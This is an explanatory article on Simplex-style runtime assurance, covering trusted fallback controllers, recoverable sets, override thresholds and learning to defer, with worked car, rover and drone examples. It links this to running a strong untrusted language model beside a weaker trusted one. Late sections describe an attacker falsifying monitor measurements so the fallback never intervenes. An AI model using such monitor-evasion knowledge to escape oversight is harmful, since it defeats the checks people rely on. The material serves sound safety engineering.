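# How the competence of a trusted fallback limits the use of an untrusted model

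## What a trusted fallback is and what it can be good or bad at

A trusted fallback is a controller, model or person that acts in place of a more capable system when that system's next action looks unsafe. The more capable system is called the untrusted model, or the untrusted controller if it steers a machine. It is untrusted because nobody can guarantee its behaviour in advance, although it may be right nearly all the time. Engineers add a fallback when they think the system is worth using despite this. Aircraft and industrial plants have used such arrangements for decades, and some developers of language models now run a strong model beside a weaker one that they trust more.

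The fallback is usually worse at the job than the untrusted model. A weak fallback may force the system to take control away from the untrusted model early and often, or it may take over rarely and do badly each time. These two problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

### A car with two controllers

Suppose a neural network has learned from experience to drive a car. It is quick and smooth, but nobody can prove what it will do on a road it has not met. The fallback is a second controller that can only brake hard in a straight line until the car stops. Engineers can check this controller completely because it is so simple. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use a similar example, a car heading for a wall, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They divide the safety machinery into a monitor, a switching rule (which they call "decision logic") and the fallback.

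Suppose the controllers run ten times a second, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 40 metres to stop. The wall is 43 metres away, and the network proposes to hold the car's speed. The monitor predicts that a tenth of a second later the car would be 41 metres from the wall and still able to stop, so the switching rule lets the proposal through. At the next step the network proposes the same thing, but the predicted distance is now 39 metres, which is too short to stop in. The switching rule therefore discards the proposal and sends the fallback's command to the wheels, which is called an override. The override keeps the car inside its recoverable set, the situations from which this particular fallback can still keep it safe.

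The switching rule must also specify when the network regains control of the car. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched rule, which returns control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from a latched rule, which also requires some further condition, such as a person's approval. A latched rule avoids the switching back and forth that an unlatched rule may cause, but it leaves the fallback driving for longer, so how well the fallback drives matters more.

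Papers differ on whether they treat the monitor and the switching rule as separate parts. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) groups them as "switching logic". *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) separates them. Its monitor measures uncertainty, and its decision logic combines the monitor's output with an older test of whether the system is still within bounds. The distinction is useful because a good monitor can be paired with a bad rule.

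### Simplex

Engineers call this layout the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) proposed it for factories that were afraid to update their software, although engineers usually credit it to the computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In one of the 1995 paper's anecdotes, a research department demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but management refused to install it because the last attempt to edit the control code had halted production.

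Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not help with this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, and if they upgrade the majority, a single bug brings down the system. Simplex dropped the requirement that the copies agree, so two controllers could give different commands as long as both met the same safety specification, which Sha and colleagues wrote separately from the performance specification. In their demonstration, audience members rewrote the software balancing an upright pole, adding any bugs they liked, while a trusted "safety unit" stood by. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

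The 2001 article added an argument about budgets. Let the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing be

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort that went into it and *k* a constant. Complexity hurts, effort helps, and a team that writes three versions has a third of the effort for each. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, poses the example of a component with a mean time to failure of ten years. Over fifteen years the formula gives it a 22% chance of surviving. Three such components with majority voting come out at 13%, even if each gets the full budget. Put a backup with a tenth of the complexity behind the single component, again at full budget, and the chance that at least one of the two still works is 89%.

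Those figures assume that failures are independent and that the switch between the parts always works correctly. The assumption that matters most here is that the system counts as working even when only the backup works. The slides give the everyday example of power steering with a mechanical backup. A driver who loses power can still steer, so the safety requirement is met, but the driver loses the ease of steering that the powered system was meant to provide. The calculation counts this as a success because it covers only whether the system survives, and leaves open how much performance is lost while the backup is in charge.

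In Sha's design, the trusted controller trades performance for stability and simplicity, and its designer tries to make the range of situations it can handle as wide as possible, according to Foo in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the article. Foo adds that this range is generally wider than the untrusted controller's, so the fallback will not restrict the untrusted controller. If that were always true, a fallback's incompetence would matter only after an override and would never cause one. But Maderbacher and colleagues report that the range engineers can *prove* for a fallback is often much smaller than its true range, and the system then takes control away from the untrusted controller unnecessarily.

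Other fields developed the same arrangement or borrowed it. Aerospace engineers call it run time assurance, and control theorists call it a safety filter. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, it is usually called a shield. Some filters never hand over full control to the fallback. They carry out the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so the car would brake a little instead of stopping abruptly. In human override, the fallback is a person, such as a safety driver in a test car. In the oversight of language models, a weaker trusted model reads what a stronger one proposes, and either the trusted model or a person may supply a replacement.

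A person can also be the untrusted component. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

### Three kinds of competence

How good the fallback is in the car example depends on at least three things: whether the brakes can stop the car from its current state, whether the passenger can still get anywhere once the braking controller is in charge, and whether the controller takes over at the right moment.

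The fallback is responsible for recovering from danger, which matters from the moment it takes over, and for doing the task well from then until the network gets control back. The monitor and the switching rule determine when it steps in, so a braking controller needs no information about the road as long as something else triggers it. People tend to confuse these three abilities because a human safety driver needs all of them to watch, decide and take the wheel. A driver may still be excellent at one and poor at another. Someone who drives very well but needs four seconds to look up and grip the wheel can do the task, but has very little ability to recover from danger at speed.

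Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems that show how widely fallbacks can differ in competence. In the first, a neural network balances a pendulum. A simple classical controller takes over whenever an index of instability, computed from the pendulum's angles and speeds, reaches 1, and returns control to the network once the index has fallen to 0.1. This fallback can both recover from instability and do the job, because the only task is to balance the pendulum.

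The second is close to the imagined car. It is a small rover that a neural network drives down a corridor about 20 metres long, with obstacles in it. A laser scanner measures the distance ahead and to either side. As an obstacle gets nearer, the safe controller caps the speed first at 1.5 metres per second and then at 1, and in the innermost zone it stops the rover and waits for a human operator. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within a tenth of a second. This fallback can only slow down and stop, and cannot steer to the end of the corridor, so it has the first competence and almost none of the second.

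Sha's sorting example separates judgement, recovery and speed. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, a slow verified one (bubble sort) is the fallback, and a small verified checker keeps the fast program from adding, altering or deleting items. Judgement is easy because checking that a list is in order takes a single pass. Recovery is complete because bubble sort can still sort the list, however badly the fast program has shuffled it. The fallback's only weakness is speed, and Sha notes that replacing bubble sort with a faster verified program would raise the lower bound on the whole system's performance. Few real tasks are this easy to check and recover from. A car cannot undo the last ten metres it has driven, and Sha notes that in physical systems it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor can then check only whether the system could still recover after the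 command.

His other example is the Boeing 777, which backs up its elaborate normal controller with a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller can fly the aircraft, so an override only makes the control somewhat less refined, whereas the rover stops until somebody comes to restart it. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way of keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. That description fits while the untrusted part is running, but after an override the system has only the features of the fallback.

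The monitor's competence at deciding when to step in is separate from the fallback's competence at recovering, but the two interact. The better the fallback recovers, the longer the monitor can wait before switching. A monitor may also be designed around too low an estimate of what the fallback can handle. In the needless switches that Maderbacher and colleagues describe, the fallback could often have coped. The switches happen because errors are rounded up during verification, which shrinks the set of situations that the switching logic accepts. A better proof might prevent these switches, but a better fallback would not.

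### Measuring the cost

Override frequency is the share of steps, or of tasks, on which an override happens. Utilisation is the share on which the untrusted model's own action goes through. When both are counted by steps, they add up to one. Some authors instead count each override once, even if it lasts forty steps, which makes figures from latched and unlatched systems hard to compare.

Conservatism means overriding actions that would have been safe. Permissiveness is the opposite, the share of safe actions that the monitor lets through. Lost value is the difference between what the combined system achieves and what the best safe behaviour would have achieved. If the best safe driver would finish a route in 20 minutes and the car takes 23, the lost value is three minutes. People who pay for such systems care most about lost value, but it is the hardest to measure. Override frequency can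 be counted from a log file, while lost value requires knowing what the best safe behaviour would have been.

A monitor can therefore have a low override frequency because it misses dangerous proposals. Suppose the network makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous. One monitor stops all 20 and also stops 49 safe ones, so its override frequency is 6.9% and its permissiveness is 95%. Another stops 10 of the dangerous proposals and nothing else, so its override frequency is 1% and its permissiveness is 100%. The second monitor looks better if we compare only override frequency, but it lets 10 dangerous actions through.

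The count also doesn't measure how much each override disrupts the trip. Ten overrides matter little if the fallback slows the car for three seconds each time, but they ruin the trip if it stops dead and waits for an operator. Hobbs and colleagues make a related point that lift doors reopening for nobody are tolerable, partly because there are almost always stairs. An untrusted controller can also lower the count by being too cautious. A network that drives at walking pace will rarely trigger an override, but it will be far less useful. For that reason, Hobbs and colleagues use the time under backup control to compare the conservatism of different safety systems only where the untrusted controller is the same.

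The rover experiment shows how much depends on that condition. In an ordinary run the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, so the speed caps of 1.5 and 1 never took effect and no stop occurred. The override count was zero, as it would have been with the monitor switched off. Nesti and colleagues then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. The monitor, the fallback and the course were unchanged, but the caps now took effect on both bends and on the straight, where the rover had begun to weave. The rover finished this faster run without a safety stop. The team had also kept the side zones narrow, because wider ones in a two-metre corridor would have caused many needless stops, and they justified this partly by saying that the network was too slow to need more. That argument relies on the untrusted part behaving well, which a Simplex design is supposed to avoid.

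## Proofs that the fallback's recovery ability limits where the untrusted controller may act

The rover's narrow side zones were acceptable only because its network happened to be slow. Control theorists who prove guarantees for such systems try to avoid assumptions like this. They let the untrusted controller propose anything, and work out which proposals a monitor can accept when it can rely only on the fallback.

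The monitor has to reject any action that leads to a state from which the fallback cannot recover. If it accepted one, the untrusted controller's next proposal might be the worst possible, and no trusted controller could then prevent an accident. The fallback's ability to recover therefore restricts the untrusted controller even on a trip where the fallback never runs.

### The recoverable set

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, build the formal definition from a safe set, a terminal set and a horizon. The safe set C contains every state that the engineers regard as acceptable, for instance every state in which the car has not hit anything. The terminal set S₀ is a part of the safe set that the fallback can hold for ever, such as the states in which the car is standing still short of the obstacle. The horizon T is how far ahead the monitor predicts what the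 fallback would do. The recoverable set is then

R(T) is the set of all states in C from which the fallback keeps the system inside C from time 0 to time T and has it inside S₀ at time T.

The terminal set is needed because staying safe for T seconds doesn't guarantee safety afterward. A fallback that keeps the car off the wall for three seconds may only have postponed the crash, but if it brings the car to a stop, the car can remain there.

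The central theorem, which Kim and colleagues credit to Gurriet and colleagues (2018), assumes that the fallback can keep the system inside S₀ forever. For every horizon T, the fallback can then also keep the system inside R(T) forever, where R(T) contains S₀ and is contained in C.

*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of a slightly more general version. With a five-second horizon, for example, the fallback might start from a state in the recoverable set and drive for one second. The new state is also recoverable if five more seconds under the fallback would keep the system safe and leave it in the terminal set. Those five seconds end at the sixth second of the original path. The system had reached the terminal set by the fifth second, and the fallback keeps it there, so it is still there at the sixth. It is also safe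 the whole way, up to the fifth second by the definition of R(T) and afterwards because the terminal set is part of the safe set. The same argument works for any length of time, so the system never leaves the recoverable set under the fallback.

With a horizon of zero, the recoverable set is just the terminal set. A longer horizon enlarges the recoverable set, because the fallback has more time to reach the terminal set.

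A controller often cannot keep a system inside the safe set that a user specifies. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, therefore distinguish the user's constraint set from a set that a controller can keep the system inside. They list three conditions for a valid fallback: its terminal set must lie inside the constraint set, its commands must stay within actuator limits, and it must keep the system in the terminal set once the system is there. They add that engineers usually pick the terminal set by physical intuition and do not necessarily verify the last condition, without which the theorem does not apply.

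### Stopping within 30 metres

For a car that can only brake in a straight line, the recoverable set is a simple formula. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the fallback brakes at *a*, the fallback can recover from speed *v* whenever

v² ≤ 2 × a × 30.

A fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² can recover from speeds up to about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h), and one that brakes at 8 m/s² can recover from up to about 21.9 m/s (79 km/h). If the network is about to pass this point at 18 m/s, the monitor must override it with the weaker fallback but not with the stronger one, even though the network drives the same way in both cases.

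Doubling the fallback's braking raises the permitted speed by only 41%, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. But at a fixed speed, doubling the braking halves the distance at which the monitor must intervene. At 15 m/s, the weaker fallback needs 28 metres to stop and the stronger one needs 14, so with the stronger fallback the network can hold its speed for almost a second longer.

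The monitor's prediction horizon also limits the speeds it can approve. The weaker fallback takes 3.9 seconds to stop from 15.5 m/s. If the monitor predicts only two seconds ahead, it cannot approve speeds above 8 m/s, because a faster car would still be moving when the prediction ends. With a long enough prediction, braking at about 1.1 m/s² would be enough for 8 m/s. Someone who saw only the override log could easily attribute this limit to the brakes instead of the monitor's short horizon.

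### Two systems with three states

Many engineers have used a simpler rule than the recoverable set. They simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch to the fallback only if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) cites an air collision avoidance system that works this way and shows with a tiny example why the rule can fail.

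Their system has a starting state, a middle state and a crash state. At each step, the switching rule chooses between the fallback and the untrusted controller. In the starting state, the fallback keeps the system where it is, and the untrusted controller moves it to the middle state. From the middle state, both controllers lead to the crash. A rule that checks only whether the next state is safe lets the untrusted controller act at the start, because the middle state is not a crash. The system then crashes on the next step. Looking further ahead does not fix this, because one can always add more states between the middle state and the crash, so that the crash lies just beyond the steps the rule checks.

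The fix is to let the untrusted controller act only if the next state is in a recoverable set. Miller and colleagues define a recoverable set, without a horizon or a terminal set, as any set of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. By the theorem above, R(T) is such a set. They prove by induction that the rule is safe. The system starts in the set. If the untrusted controller acts, the next state is in the set because the rule checked it, and if the fallback acts, the next state is in the set by definition. The proof doesn't depend on how good the untrusted controller is. In the example, the recoverable set contains only the starting state, so the rule never lets the untrusted controller act and the system never crashes.

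Their second example differs only in that the untrusted controller returns from the middle state to the start instead of crashing. On its own, it would stay safe, alternating between the two states forever. But the fallback still crashes from the middle state, so the recoverable set is still only the starting state. The rule therefore still refuses every proposal, and utilisation is zero.

Now suppose somebody repairs the fallback so that it, too, can return from the middle state to the start. The recoverable set then contains both safe states, so the monitor accepts every proposal and utilisation rises from zero to 100%. The repaired fallback never runs, and it raises utilisation only by being able to recover from the middle state.

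Miller and colleagues present the second example as evidence that the recoverable-set rule is not optimal. They prove that if any safe switching rule exists, a designer can find the best one by penalising unsafe states heavily enough and then maximising reward. The penalty must outweigh all the reward the system could ever collect, even when it is discounted because the crash comes as late as possible. In most simulated scenarios, rules they trained this way used the untrusted controller more.

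But the better rule for the three-state system works only because the model fixes what the untrusted controller will do in the middle state, so the designer knows it in advance. A fully untrusted controller might return to the start a thousand times and crash on the next visit, so refusing to let it act is the only safe choice. Utilisation therefore falls to zero when the fallback is weak and the designer has no reliable knowledge of the untrusted controller. Better knowledge of either one would allow more utilisation.

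In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) present a compromise that does not rely on the untrusted controller's usual behaviour. Before taking the system out of the fallback's region, the untrusted controller must submit a complete sequence of commands that leads back. The monitor simulates the sequence and, if it passes the check, stores it and executes the first command. At the next step, the untrusted controller must submit a new sequence. If that one fails the check, the system carries out the rest of the stored sequence and then hands over to the fallback permanently. Abate and colleagues prove that a system that starts inside the fallback's region always stays safe under this procedure. In Miller's second example, the untrusted controller could submit "go to the middle, then return", and the monitor could accept it.

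A test of the procedure used a one-tenth-scale race car driven by a person. Under a rule taken from *Back to the Future*, the car had to be going faster than 2 m/s when it passed a "clock tower" 2.54 metres from the start. The fallback could only brake, and it could be certain of stopping before the tower only if the car was going no faster than 1.66 m/s at the starting line and slower further on. If the monitor had held the driver to those limits, the car could never have passed the tower. The monitor let the car exceed them because the driver had submitted a plan that reached the required speed. When the driver later proposed inputs that might have broken the rule, the system ran the stored plan and the car passed the tower fast enough.

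The stored plan temporarily extends the fallback, but it must end where the fallback can take over, so a larger fallback region makes acceptable plans easier to find. Abate and colleagues likewise conclude that the monitor will report a fault less often if engineers put more work into the fallback beforehand.

### How much authority the fallback needs

Braking strength is an example of what control engineers call authority, the size of the largest correction a controller can make. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies mobile phone networks in which a learned policy shifts traffic between cells and a verified fallback takes over near overload. The paper requires the fallback to have strictly more authority than the learned policy, because otherwise the fallback could not undo what the policy did.

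A simplified version of his model with a single cell shows why. Let *x* be the cell's deviation from its target load, with overload at 1. Load problems compound, so without correction the deviation grows by a factor ρ at each step. Al-Eryani uses 1.48 in one set of experiments and 1.08 in another. At 1.48, a cell on the edge of overload would go from 1 to 1.48 in one step, so the fallback must remove 0.48 per step to hold it there. If it can remove only 0.24, the largest deviation it can hold is 0.5. A cell at 0.6 is not overloaded, but the fallback can no longer bring it back, since even at full effort it leaves the cell at about 0.65 after one step and higher after the next. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to confuse the safe set with the recoverable set, because a monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set will switch too late.

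If both controllers have the same authority and the learned policy pushes the load upwards from its target, the fallback can undo one step of pushing at a growth factor of 1.48, but not two. At a factor of 1.08, it can undo nine steps but not ten. Doubling the fallback's authority raises these limits to two and fourteen steps. These figures ignore random disturbances and assume that the overload limit is further away. Equal authority can therefore be enough if the monitor switches early, though Al-Eryani's wording might suggest otherwise. His requirement makes most sense when the monitor is slow.

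*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) proves safety for a car whose fallback brakes exactly as hard as the untrusted controller can accelerate. The car starts from rest in front of a wall. If it accelerates at the maximum rate over half of the free distance, it needs the other half to stop, so the system is safe if the fallback takes over by the halfway point. With 30 metres of free road, the untrusted controller may drive the first 15. If the fallback could brake twice as hard, the same reasoning would let the untrusted controller drive the first 20.

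The team, at NASA's Langley Research Center, checked this proof with a program that verifies every logical step. Their general rule requires the engineer to prove three things. First, the system must start safe and satisfy either the monitor's condition or a handover condition. Second, while the monitor allows the untrusted controller to run, the system must remain safe and satisfy the handover condition by the time the monitor detects a problem. Third, the fallback must keep the system safe from any state that satisfies the handover condition, however long the fallback runs. The handover condition in effect describes a recoverable set.

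More authority helps only up to a point. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker whose phones generated real extra traffic in one cell. The fallback kept the network safe with up to 2.0 extra sessions per period but lost control at 5.0. The monitor had accurate measurements throughout and switched to the fallback when it should have, so a better monitor would not have helped.

### The largest possible recoverable set

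Every fallback has a largest recoverable set. Miller and colleagues point out that combining any two recoverable sets for the same fallback gives another, so combining them all gives the largest. A more demanding comparison is with the best possible fallback. Control theorists use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which at least one controller could keep the system safe forever. This set depends on the physics, the actuators and the safe set, but not on the choice of fallback.

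Suppose a car 30 metres from an obstacle can brake at 8 m/s² but cannot steer around it, and its fallback is tuned to brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort. The fallback can recover from speeds up to 15.5 m/s, while the kernel extends to 21.9 m/s. A monitor that prevents the network from driving at 25 m/s doesn't restrict it unnecessarily, because no controller could stop the car in time from that speed. If the monitor stops the network at 18 m/s, it does so only because the fallback brakes too weakly, and a better fallback would let the network continue. The gap between the fallback's set and the kernel therefore consists of the states that a better fallback could open to the network. If the car can also steer around the obstacle, both the kernel and the gap grow.

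Under the recoverable-set rule, utilisation is zero in both three-state systems, but for different reasons. In the first, no controller could survive the middle state, so the kernel contains only the starting state and the gap is empty. In the second, the kernel contains both safe states, but the fallback's set contains only one. Only the second fallback needs replacing, which an engineer could not tell from utilisation alone.

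In practice, engineers can use only the states from which they have proved the fallback can recover. Like Maderbacher and colleagues, Abate and Coogan note in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) that this proved set may be smaller than the fallback's true set. The true set in turn lies inside the kernel. Better verification brings the proved set closer to the true set, and a better fallback brings the true set closer to the kernel.

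Van Wijk and colleagues plot such a comparison for an object that moves along a line, pushed either way by a limited force. The fallback's set is visibly smaller than the kernel, although the force limit is the same for both, because the fallback must bring the object back to the terminal set and also keep it there. To make the terminal set easy to verify, the designer must choose gentle settings that never reach the force limit there, and these settings bring the object back more slowly from far away. Separating the two jobs enlarges the fallback's set considerably.

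The gap has two weaknesses as a measure. First, computing the kernel takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues computed it for a robot described by four numbers, but they call the method prohibitive for high-dimensional systems in real time. Second, the gap counts states without weighting them by how often the untrusted controller would visit them or what it would gain there. In the braking example, a network that would never exceed 12 m/s anyway loses nothing, however large the gap.

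### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees depend on a model of how the system responds to the fallback. Suppose the engineers computed the recoverable set for braking at 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The monitor will allow a speed of 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres away. The car then needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s even with the fallback braking as hard as it can.

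Real roads can be worse than uniformly slippery because a car's left and right wheels may have different grip, a case Gacsi and colleagues study. If each wheel brakes as hard as it can, the car may spin. The driver or the control system can keep the car straight by reducing braking on the side with more grip, but this increases the stopping distance. A fallback that only brakes can therefore fail by spinning or by stopping too late, so its recoverable set has to account for rotation as well as speed.

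The standard response to an uncertain model is to require recovery in the worst case. Abate and Coogan define safety so that it must hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. If braking may turn out to be anything from 4 to 8 m/s², the monitor must use 4 m/s², so the network is restricted to 15.5 m/s even on a dry day, the same limit as for a fallback known to brake at 4 m/s². Their method also encloses the possible future states in boxes larger than necessary, because the exact shapes take too long to compute, and this can shrink the usable region further.

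Time between checks is another source of error. A car at 15 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle passes the test for the weaker fallback. If the monitor checks again half a second later, the car has covered another 7.5 metres and can no longer stop before the obstacle. The monitor must therefore test where the car could be at the next check. Slagel and colleagues discovered during the proof that they needed to limit the time between checks. Van Wijk and colleagues assume that they test the predicted path at points close enough together, and Gacsi and colleagues warn that testing at separate instants may affect the guarantee.

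The proofs also take the safe set as given. For example, a fallback that needs 28 metres to stop from 15 m/s can avoid an obstacle that the monitor correctly places at 30 metres. If a pedestrian steps out at 20 metres, the fallback will brake correctly but will not stop in time. The theorem still holds because it covers only the safe set the engineers specified, which did not account for the pedestrian.

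Finally, the monitor must be able to determine the true state of the system. Al-Eryani's main theorem concerns an attacker who can falsify up to *q* of the monitor's measurement channels. With no measurement noise, a monitor that waits to switch to the fallback until the state has actually left its trigger zone can guarantee safety only if the state could still be determined after deleting any 2*q* channels. Otherwise the attacker can make a safe path and an unsafe one produce identical readings. In one simulation of six cells, the attacker steered the monitor's estimate towards zero while the true load left the safe set at step 16 and rose to more than 50 times the limit, and the fallback never took over. A more cautious monitor, which acted on the worst state consistent with its readings, switched at step 13 and kept the network safe. But with this monitor, an attacker who can push the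 load as far as the trigger can force the fallback to take over at will, which keeps the network safe but prevents the learned policy from acting.

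## Calculations of what an override is worth

An engineer who follows the recoverable-set rule blocks every action that might lead to an accident, however much useful work is lost. The rule does not suit many systems, either because no proof covers them or because their operators will accept some risk. The alternative is to put a value on each outcome and override whenever the fallback's output is worth more on average than the untrusted model's. The fallback's most important quality is then how well it does the task.

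### The override threshold

Suppose an untrusted model handles requests one at a time. A good output is worth *u*, a bad one does harm *H*, and the fallback's output is worth *v*. If the next output is bad with probability *p*, letting it through is worth on average

(1 − p)u − pH

and overriding it is worth *v*. Overriding is therefore better whenever

p > (u − v)/(u + H).

The risk threshold for an override is the value a needless override loses, divided by the difference in value between a good output and a bad one. If a good output is worth u = 100, a bad one does H = 10,000 in harm, and the fallback is worth 40, the threshold is 60/10,100, or about 0.59%. With a fallback worth 80, it drops to 0.20%. An output with a 0.4% risk is worth 59.6 on average, so the operator should let it through if the fallback is worth 40 and override it if the fallback is worth 80.

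A fallback that is better at the task thus raises the value of the whole system but makes overriding more frequent. In the braking example, stronger brakes made overriding less frequent because they let the network drive faster before the monitor had to step in. The effects differ because ability at the task enters the formula through *v*, while ability to recover enters mainly through *H*. If the fallback learned to repair most of the damage from a bad output, so that *H* fell from 10,000 to 1,000, the threshold for *v* = 40 would rise to 5.5% and the untrusted model would act more often. An engineer who improves a fallback in both respects has to calculate the new threshold to know whether overrides will become more or less frequent.

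Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, set up a similar trade-off for a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. They assign a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted airspace and α for deploying the parachute. In a single-step version, the parachute should open when the chance of leaving the airspace exceeds α, which is 10% if α = 0.1.

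A flight has many steps, however, and a parachute can't be retracted once deployed. The single-step rule compares deploying now with never deploying, and leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the chance of drifting out is 15%, but in two seconds the monitor will show for certain whether that will happen, and the parachute will still work. Deploying now carries a penalty of 0.1, while waiting carries an average penalty of 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. Instead of using the single-step rule, Lazarus and colleagues train the switching rule on whole simulated flights.

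### When the monitor makes mistakes

Real monitors don't report exact probabilities. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, and the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The fallback replaces 590 outputs, or 5.9% of the total, and 84% of the replaced outputs were good.

The overrides are worthwhile despite the high share of false alarms, because a flagged output has a 16% chance of being bad, far above either threshold. Each false alarm loses 60 with the weaker fallback and 20 with the stronger one, or 2.97 and 0.99 per task when averaged over all 10,000 tasks. The five bad outputs that the monitor misses lose about 5 per task, more than all the false alarms combined. The whole system averages 91.4 per task with the weaker fallback and 93.8 with the stronger one, compared with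 −1 for the untrusted model alone.

With this monitor, the override frequency is 5.9% for both fallbacks. It changes only if the operator adjusts the monitor to suit the fallback. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 99% of bad outputs but flags 15% of good ones. Per 10,000 tasks, it stops four more bad outputs than the current setting and causes 990 more false alarms. With the weaker fallback, the extra catches gain 40,160 and the extra false alarms lose 59,400, so the operator should keep the current setting. With the stronger fallback, the extra catches gain 40,320 and the extra false alarms lose 19,800, so the operator should switch, which raises the override frequency to 15.8%.

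At the original setting, an output that passes the monitor still has a 0.05% chance of being bad. Once the fallback is worth more than about 94.6, even that risk is above the threshold, and the operator should stop using the untrusted model. Replacing a good fallback with a very good one can therefore reduce utilisation from 94% to zero.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The override threshold is a form of a much older result. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a program that sorts items into classes should decline to answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) states the problem with three costs, one for a correct answer, one for a wrong answer and one for declining, which must lie between the other two. The program should decline when its chance of error exceeds

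(cost of declining − cost of a correct answer)/(cost of a wrong answer − cost of a correct answer).

Writing the three costs as −v for declining, −u for a correct answer and H for a wrong one gives the override threshold.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of 0.2. The program answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. Similarly, a monitor only has to determine which side of the threshold an output falls on. Even this is hard to check at thresholds as low as those given earlier. In a batch of 500 outputs, a risk of 0.20% produces one bad output on average and a risk of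 0.59% produces about three, so an operator needs thousands of outputs to distinguish the two risks reliably.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, as if whoever took over did equally well on every case. Research on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right on that case. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes this as a generalisation of Chow's rule. A fixed penalty of 0.2, for example, corresponds to an expert who has an 80% chance of being right on every case.

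A fallback's average competence can be a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose an untrusted model is right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and one case in ten is hard. A fallback that is right on 80% of both kinds should take the hard cases, raising combined accuracy from 95.1% to 97.1%. A second fallback is right on 88% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. Its average accuracy of 84.7% is higher than the first fallback's 80%, but it should never take over because the untrusted model is more accurate on both kinds of case.

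Several later papers add practical complications:

- Calling the fallback may cost something. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies two models in sequence and proves that the first should defer only if the gain in the chance of a correct answer exceeds the cost of running the second. A wrong decision about deferring loses an amount proportional to the difference between the two models' error rates, much as a false alarm above loses u − v.
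- There may be several fallbacks. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the system should then compare its own best answer with whichever expert is likeliest to be right on the case. An extra expert who is never the best on any case adds nothing.
- Human experts have limited time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes requests to experts who can become congested, so the cost of deferring depends on how busy they are. The system also gets delayed feedback, and only on the cases it defers.

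If the reviewer in the earlier example could handle only 300 of the 590 flagged outputs, the operator would have to raise the threshold or let a queue build up. A fallback can therefore be too slow to support a low threshold even if it handles each case extremely well.

### Recovery regret

The calculations so far treat tasks as separate, but a braking car's position affects everything it can do next. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure for such cases, which they call recovery regret:

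RR = E[ I(s) × (V*(s) − Q*(s, f(s))) ].

Here *s* is a state, and I(s) is 1 if the fallback acts there and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the best total reward attainable from *s*. Q*(s, f(s)) is the total reward if the fallback chooses the next action and the best possible controller takes over afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. The average E is over the states that the combined system visits, with early visits weighted more heavily. The measure is thus a weighted sum of the reward lost by letting the fallback choose the action in each state where it acts.

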